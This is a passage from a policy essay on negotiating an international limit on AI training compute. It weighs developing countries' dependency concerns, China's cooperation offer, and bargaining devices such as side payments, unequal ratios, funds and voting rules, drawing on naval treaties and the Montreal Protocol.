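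In July the group brought the same priorities to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. Its delegate called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said that success would be measured by the number of developing countries with better access to infrastructure, financing and technology (G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026)). The South Centre, a research organisation run jointly by developing countries, warned of growing "dependence on external AI solutions", including some trained on those countries' own data (South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

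Regional and other groups have taken similar positions. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy focuses mainly on using AI for development. African participants in a 2025 dialogue organised by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, rejected "passive dependency" and called for self-determination, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). Yao reports that the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, want the UN at the centre of AI governance.

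The UN's consultation before the Geneva meeting suggests that governments rank these concerns above safety. It drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The report doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones. A government could also put capacity-building first without thinking the danger is small, because it may expect others to deal with it.

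None of these statements mentions a limit on training compute. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs listed four areas where views were converging. The list, as reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes the gaps in computing power between countries but no restriction on training. Three lawyers who read the national statements found little in them about a forum for keeping AI from threatening peace or security, and thought universal access was the only theme that could produce commitments (EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026)).

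The charge that a treaty threshold would entrench dependency is an inference from complaints about access, chip controls and exclusion. The inference seems safe for a treaty that two governments wrote and everyone else had to join, but it is weaker for one negotiated at the UN. Blocs also write their statements to win money and technology, so these probably overstate how firmly each member would hold out.

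Civil society groups have used stronger language than governments. In a joint statement published by the African digital policy group CIPESA (2026), networks across the developing world said that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and blamed American and Chinese companies alike.

### China's offer

China has addressed these complaints more directly than the United States has. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters there. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia (Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026)).

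The next day Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Split equally among the G77's members, the 5,000 places would come to about 37 per country, so the training is mostly symbolic.

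Chinese models are probably a bigger attraction, because many are free to download while most American models are behind paywalls. In June, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the new organisation while the G7 was discussing whether to limit access to American models to trusted allies (Quartz). The US government had just cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. China's ambassador in Geneva told the Global Dialogue that countries should be able to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026).

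Chinese supply creates dependence too. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips with DeepSeek's published models, and presents this as sovereignty. Malaysia would keep the models if relations soured, but it would still need new chips and spare parts from China. Yao also writes that cooperation should not create new forms of technological dependency.

In a negotiation over a threshold, this offer's value to Beijing is political. China could present a demand for a higher threshold, or a refusal to sign, as a defence of developing countries, much as it did over the test ban in 1963. A state that had just received Chinese models and training would have some reason to support that position.

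But China could not easily combine this role with the one Scher and colleagues give it, as joint approver of other countries' training runs. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned against gatekeeping and might find a second gatekeeper in Beijing no easier to accept than the one in Washington.

### Would permitted models be good enough?

Defenders of a limit can reply that dependent countries would still get better AI every year, because developers would keep improving models below the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 10^24 and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a 10^24 run five years from now would match one of about 2.4×10^26 today and might cost $400,000. A state far behind could build its own model at that level, or use one of the many that others had published.

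That outcome would defeat a treaty meant to stop AI from becoming dangerous, which is why the Scher draft also restricts research on algorithms. The better the treaty works, the less models below the limit improve, so the drafters cannot fully promise both safety and steady progress to the countries they want to join.

They could instead promise that everyone would eventually be equal under the limit. Suppose a ban starts at 10^26 and the treaty body cuts the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, so that the most capable new model anyone may train stays about the same. Training a model at the limit gets cheaper each year because it takes less compute and each unit of compute costs less. At the rates assumed above, the cost falls from $140 million to $36 million after one year, $9 million after two and $2.4 million after three. Within a few years, almost any government could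 afford to train a model as good as the best new one in the United States.

Cost would then no longer keep a state dependent, but three other things might. The leading states would keep their exempt older models, a division similar to the two classes of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign inspectors could delay or refuse a licence. And a state without chips would still have to buy or rent them from a few suppliers. How much these matter depends on what the treaty says about existing models, licences and chips, and very little on whether its ban starts at 10^25 or 10^26.

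### Would racing leave them worse off?

The other reply is that developing countries are already dependent, and a race would make it worse. The compute used for the largest models grew about four- or fivefold a year over the past decade, while a fixed budget bought perhaps 30% more each year. At those rates, a state with a constant budget falls behind the frontier by a further factor of three or four each year, and a limit would stop that gap from widening.

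American policy supports this argument. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States was ahead of China "and everyone else" and would keep it that way (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June was issued without a treaty. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, seems to blame the race itself. He complained that a handful of companies were promoting a race "with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

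A country can fall further behind the frontier without becoming more dependent, though. If it needs a model for its clinics and schools, it may not care how far it lags behind the largest training run, as long as several suppliers sell something good enough. The race helps because American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and China gives models away partly to win them. African policymakers have negotiated with Huawei over converting existing data centres to use Chinese chips, according to TechRepublic, and a country that Washington refuses can try Beijing.

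A treaty that both powers enforced together might remove that choice. If Washington and Beijing jointly decided who could buy chips and which training runs could proceed, a state refused by one could no longer turn to the other. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the NPT's nuclear suppliers. This part of the dependency charge holds even if computing gets cheaper, because lower prices don't help a state that nobody will sell to.

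The danger from advanced AI could outweigh all of this. If the drafters are right about it, a catastrophe would be as bad for countries that never trained a model as for those that did, and a choice of suppliers would matter little by comparison. A government that doubts the danger would see the treaty as an agreement between its two main suppliers to restrict what it can buy. Several governments that spoke in New York seem closer to this view, and a treaty would have to offer them something besides safety.

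## What can be traded to settle on one number

In the invented three-state example, A is the leading state, B is its rival and C is far behind. If all three put a modest value on reducing the danger (r = 0.8), A loses from every limit below its planned run of 10^27 FLOP, while B and C gain. They could still reach a deal if B or C gave A something worth more than its loss. Economists call this a side payment, and the table measures it in the same units as the payoffs.

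| Limit (FLOP) | Least A would accept | Most B would pay | Most B and C would pay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10^24 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 10^23 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Without a payment, A refuses every limit in the table. If B pays A 0.8, both states gain from two of the limits, by 0.3 each at 10^26 and 0.1 each at 10^25. At 10^24, A needs more compensation than B gains, so C would have to add at least 0.2. This is worthwhile for C, because moving the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 is worth 0.8 to it. At the two higher limits, C can leave the payment to B and still get the extra safety.

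China has suspended its export controls on rare earths but not ended them, so, in B's position, it could offer the United States a lasting supply. If the leader were the more worried of the two, it would compensate the laggard instead. For example, with r at 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B, A gains 0.5 from a limit of 10^25 and B loses 0.3, so A could compensate B for signing.

However, neither side can observe the other's r. A leader that would sign without payment has a reason to sound unworried, because B might then pay it to sign.

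*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) also cites an earlier result that some games lose their efficient outcome once players can pay each other. In the paper's own model, payments work as if a mediator collected the promised money and enforced the promises. Nobody could enforce payments between Washington and Beijing, so each would have to trust the other to pay.

### Unequal limits

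States that cannot agree on one number could accept different ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. The ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American total. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so the American negotiators held out for 60%.

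Japan got other things in return. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), it kept the new battleship Mutsu in exchange for scrapping more old ships, while the Americans finished two battleships and Britain could build two. The three powers also agreed in Article XIX (reproduced by HistoryCentral) to leave some fortifications and naval bases as they were, which kept the American bases in Guam and the Philippines weak.

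The ratio was also better for Japan than it sounded. When the talks began, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the United States and only 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that Japan could gain from a smaller American fleet even if it had to limit its own, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, believed instead that war was inevitable and that American industrial strength was a reason for Japan to arm as thoroughly as it could.

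The aide's side eventually won. In 1930 the Japanese government accepted ratios for smaller warships over the naval staff's objections, and a nationalist shot the prime minister that November. Japan later demanded equal ceilings, which the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

An unequal compute limit would mainly win over the leader. With r at 1.2, a limit of 10^26 for everyone gives A a payoff of −0.1, because A cuts back and B does not. If A stops at 10^26 and B at 10^25, each gives up one order of magnitude and gets 0.2, so A signs. B gets much less than the 1.5 it would get under the uniform limit, but more than it gets without a treaty.

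Beijing would probably find a ratio harder to accept than Tokyo did. Japan's ratio was slightly above its actual strength, but China may have about a tenth of American computing power. A 5:3 ratio would let China close much of the gap, so Washington would refuse, while a 10:1 ratio would openly contradict China's demand for equal rights to develop AI. Any ratio would also need revising as China's chip supply changed, and Japan's exit shows that the weaker state may leave if it comes to see its ratio as an insult.

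### Delays and money

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. Rich countries had to phase out CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions for both.

The delay was not enough for China and India. They joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years, $510 million for the next three, and $965 million for 2024–26, a record according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), which also reports that 99.5% of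 ozone-depleting substances are now gone.

A similar delay would not work for a compute ban. A poor country that went on using CFCs for ten years added a little to a problem that the other members were already reducing, but if AI treaty drafters are right, a single training run above the limit could cause the catastrophe. The leader would also refuse a delay for its rival. If A had to stop at 10^25 while B continued at 10^26, A would sign only if r were above 2.6, twice the value it needs to accept a uniform limit of 10^26.

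A treaty could more safely give states that are far behind extra time to meet its other duties. They might get ten years before needing approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while the ban at 10^24 applied to them from the start. Foreign companies would then have a reason to move their experiments to those states, so the delay would have to exclude foreign companies. Members would also argue about which states qualified. The United States has proposed reclassifying China as a developed country under the Montreal Protocol, which would speed up China's cuts and end its payments from the protocol's fund.

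Funding on the scale of the Montreal Protocol's would greatly help states that are far behind. If a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, $965 million would pay for almost 700 runs just under that size, or about five for each member of the Group of 77. It would help South Korea much less, since it plans to spend $3.5 billion on its next AI programme and wants independence more than a subsidy.

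Recipients would also depend on donors renewing their contributions. In July 2026 some members of the Montreal Protocol pointed out that the estimated need for 2027–29 was far above the previous budget, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Experts had lowered the estimate to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion by November, when governments met in Kigali to negotiate the next budget. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reported concern that financial pressures would make a large package difficult. The protocol's fund has still lasted 35 years, a better record than that of most promises to share technology.

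### Access that a supplier can withdraw

Followers and states far behind both want chips, computing time and good models, so a leader could offer these to states that accept its number. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers have proposed this for states behind the frontier. Some think leading states might like it too, because it would give their companies a larger share of the world market.

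Once a state has registered its chips, admitted inspectors and cancelled its training plans, the supplier has what it wanted and can cut off access. Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, and nuclear suppliers narrowed the access to nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. A government that remembered either case would heavily discount a promise of access.

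*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes two ways the United States could make believable a promise not to trample its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. That is a harder promise than access, but the same methods could apply to access. Costly signals are expensive steps that show a government means what it says, or that make breaking its word less attractive. Foreclosure guarantees are steps that leave a government hardly able to break its word even if it wanted to.

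A supplier could make its promise to keep supplying more credible by placing a large deposit with a neutral bank, which it would forfeit if it stopped. It could also deliver several years' worth of chips at the start or publish the weights of an approved model, neither of which it could easily take back. But a state with a large stock of chips could leave the treaty and race to build more powerful AI, and anyone could train a published model further.

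Controls meant to stop states from leaving the treaty would make promises of access even less believable, because a supplier could use them against chips it had already delivered. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the licensing mechanism, it might be able to restrict the other's chips through deliberate flaws.

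Aarne and Petrie consider putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. They think doubling the security overhead, say from 5% to 10%, would be tolerable. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they trusted the blocs not to collude, but many of them would see a treaty run jointly by Washington and Beijing as collusion.

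Offering access to AI technology would work best with states that already depend on foreign suppliers and would lose little by trusting them. American export controls give Washington something to trade, but it both loosened and tightened them within about a year. China, which is trying to replace American chips with its own, would want something that Washington could not reverse.

### Two lines, or one that falls

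A treaty could ban training above a high number and require a licence above a lower one. With a ban at 10^27 and licensing from 10^25, American developers might not have to cancel anything, and governments worried about safety would get some supervision of large runs. States far behind would not reach either threshold for years.

The effect of the compromise depends on how many runs the licensing authority approves. If it approves every run, the lower threshold only adds paperwork. If it refuses most of them, the ban has in effect moved down to 10^25, and the leader has lost what it bargained for. Followers would also care about who issues the licences.

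States could also agree on a limit that starts near the leader's plans and falls on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. By then, chemical companies had developed substitutes, which made the later steps cheaper than governments had expected. AI developers could also find substitutes for compute, but these would defeat the purpose of the limit.

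A falling limit can also give one state a reason to block later reductions. In the three-state example, suppose r is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the limit drops to 10^26 and later to 10^25. A gets −0.1 at the first stage and 0.1 at the second. B gets 1.1 and then 0.9, so it would rather stop after the first stage. A would want the second reduction to be automatic, because B would block it if it could. Relying on later steps is risky, as with SALT II, whose ceiling was due to fall after two years but which the Senate never voted on.

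### A vote on the next number

A state might accept a threshold it dislikes if it could help change the number later. In the earlier example, a South Korean government that gives double weight to its own lost compute gets −0.4 from a ban at 10^25 and 0.8 from one at 10^26. Suppose the treaty starts at 10^25 and the members review the number after three years. Looking twelve years ahead, this government would sign if it thought the review had a better than 44% chance of raising the limit to 10^26 for good.

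Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that chance would depend on the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council, which must act by consensus. Any other member could recommend an amendment, but the council would not have to adopt it. An amendment that both accepted would take effect for all members. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything.

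The two council members would also control challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites. These need the council's consensus, so only the United States and China could block visits to their own territory. The two countries would still have their own intelligence services to watch each other.

Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can act quickly and because any agreement depends on these two states. They compare it to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members. They leave membership open to negotiation and expect that states with special leverage over AI might join.

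A seat could therefore be a side payment. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, so both would have a strong claim to one. But if every new member had a veto, the council would find it harder to lower the limit as algorithms improved. Because a veto can only block changes, it is also more useful to a state that likes the initial limit than to one that wants to change it.

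Under the Montreal Protocol, when members can't reach consensus on changing the cuts for chemicals it already covers, two-thirds of them can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every member. Developing and developed countries also have seven seats each on the committee that runs the protocol's fund. Members have always changed the cuts by consensus in practice, but developing countries know that the others can't outvote them as a group.

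The leading states would probably reject this rule for compute. In the example, C does best with a limit of 10^24, under which A loses 0.9. A majority of states like C could vote for that limit and leave the United States and China to bear nearly all of the loss. Supporters of a strict ban would worry instead that states eager for better models would vote to raise the limit. A compromise might let the wider membership block any increase while the United States and China kept a veto over cuts, but a state that signed hoping for a higher limit would gain nothing from it.

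### Two states first, or many

How many states have to agree depends partly on the limit. In the example, only A and B have to agree to a limit of 10^25, because C's planned run is below it. At 10^23, C's agreement matters too. If A and B accepted that limit without C, C's run of 10^24 would be the largest in the world, and C would get 2.4 from staying out and 2.2 from signing. C's signature would be worth 0.8 to each of the others, so they could easily make up the 0.2 difference. In reality, dozens of states could be in C's position, and each could hold out for more.

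Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead, then bring in everyone else before the next closest country can catch up. They expect the two powers' influence to persuade most states to join. Some would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and others would face economic sanctions. As a last resort, their draft authorises members to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities in any state, signatory or not, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The threat of force would make staying out less attractive, but it would also strengthen the complaint that two powers had imposed their limit on the rest.

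The timing of a two-state deal would affect its terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' incentives when they enter an agreement may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state. If Washington and Beijing signed first, they would next have to worry about a state such as France or South Korea, which could demand more in return for joining as its programme grew.

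An agreement among a small group of states is more workable when AI chips are concentrated. Scher and Thiergart observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that concentrating chips, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Trading chips for signatures has the opposite effect, because inspectors would also need to rely on each government that receives a large shipment. Selling computing time from data centres in existing member states would avoid this, though the buyer would be easier to cut off than if it owned the chips.

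Negotiators could also agree that the treaty would take effect only once enough states had joined. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A compute treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and enough other states for the members to hold, say, 90% of the world's AI chips, so that no small state could delay it alone.

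The number could also depend on which states joined. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a naval treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if the other parties to the Washington treaty agreed to the same limit, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. A similar clause in a compute treaty would reassure a leading state that feared falling behind, but any state named in the clause could raise the limit for everyone by refusing to sign.
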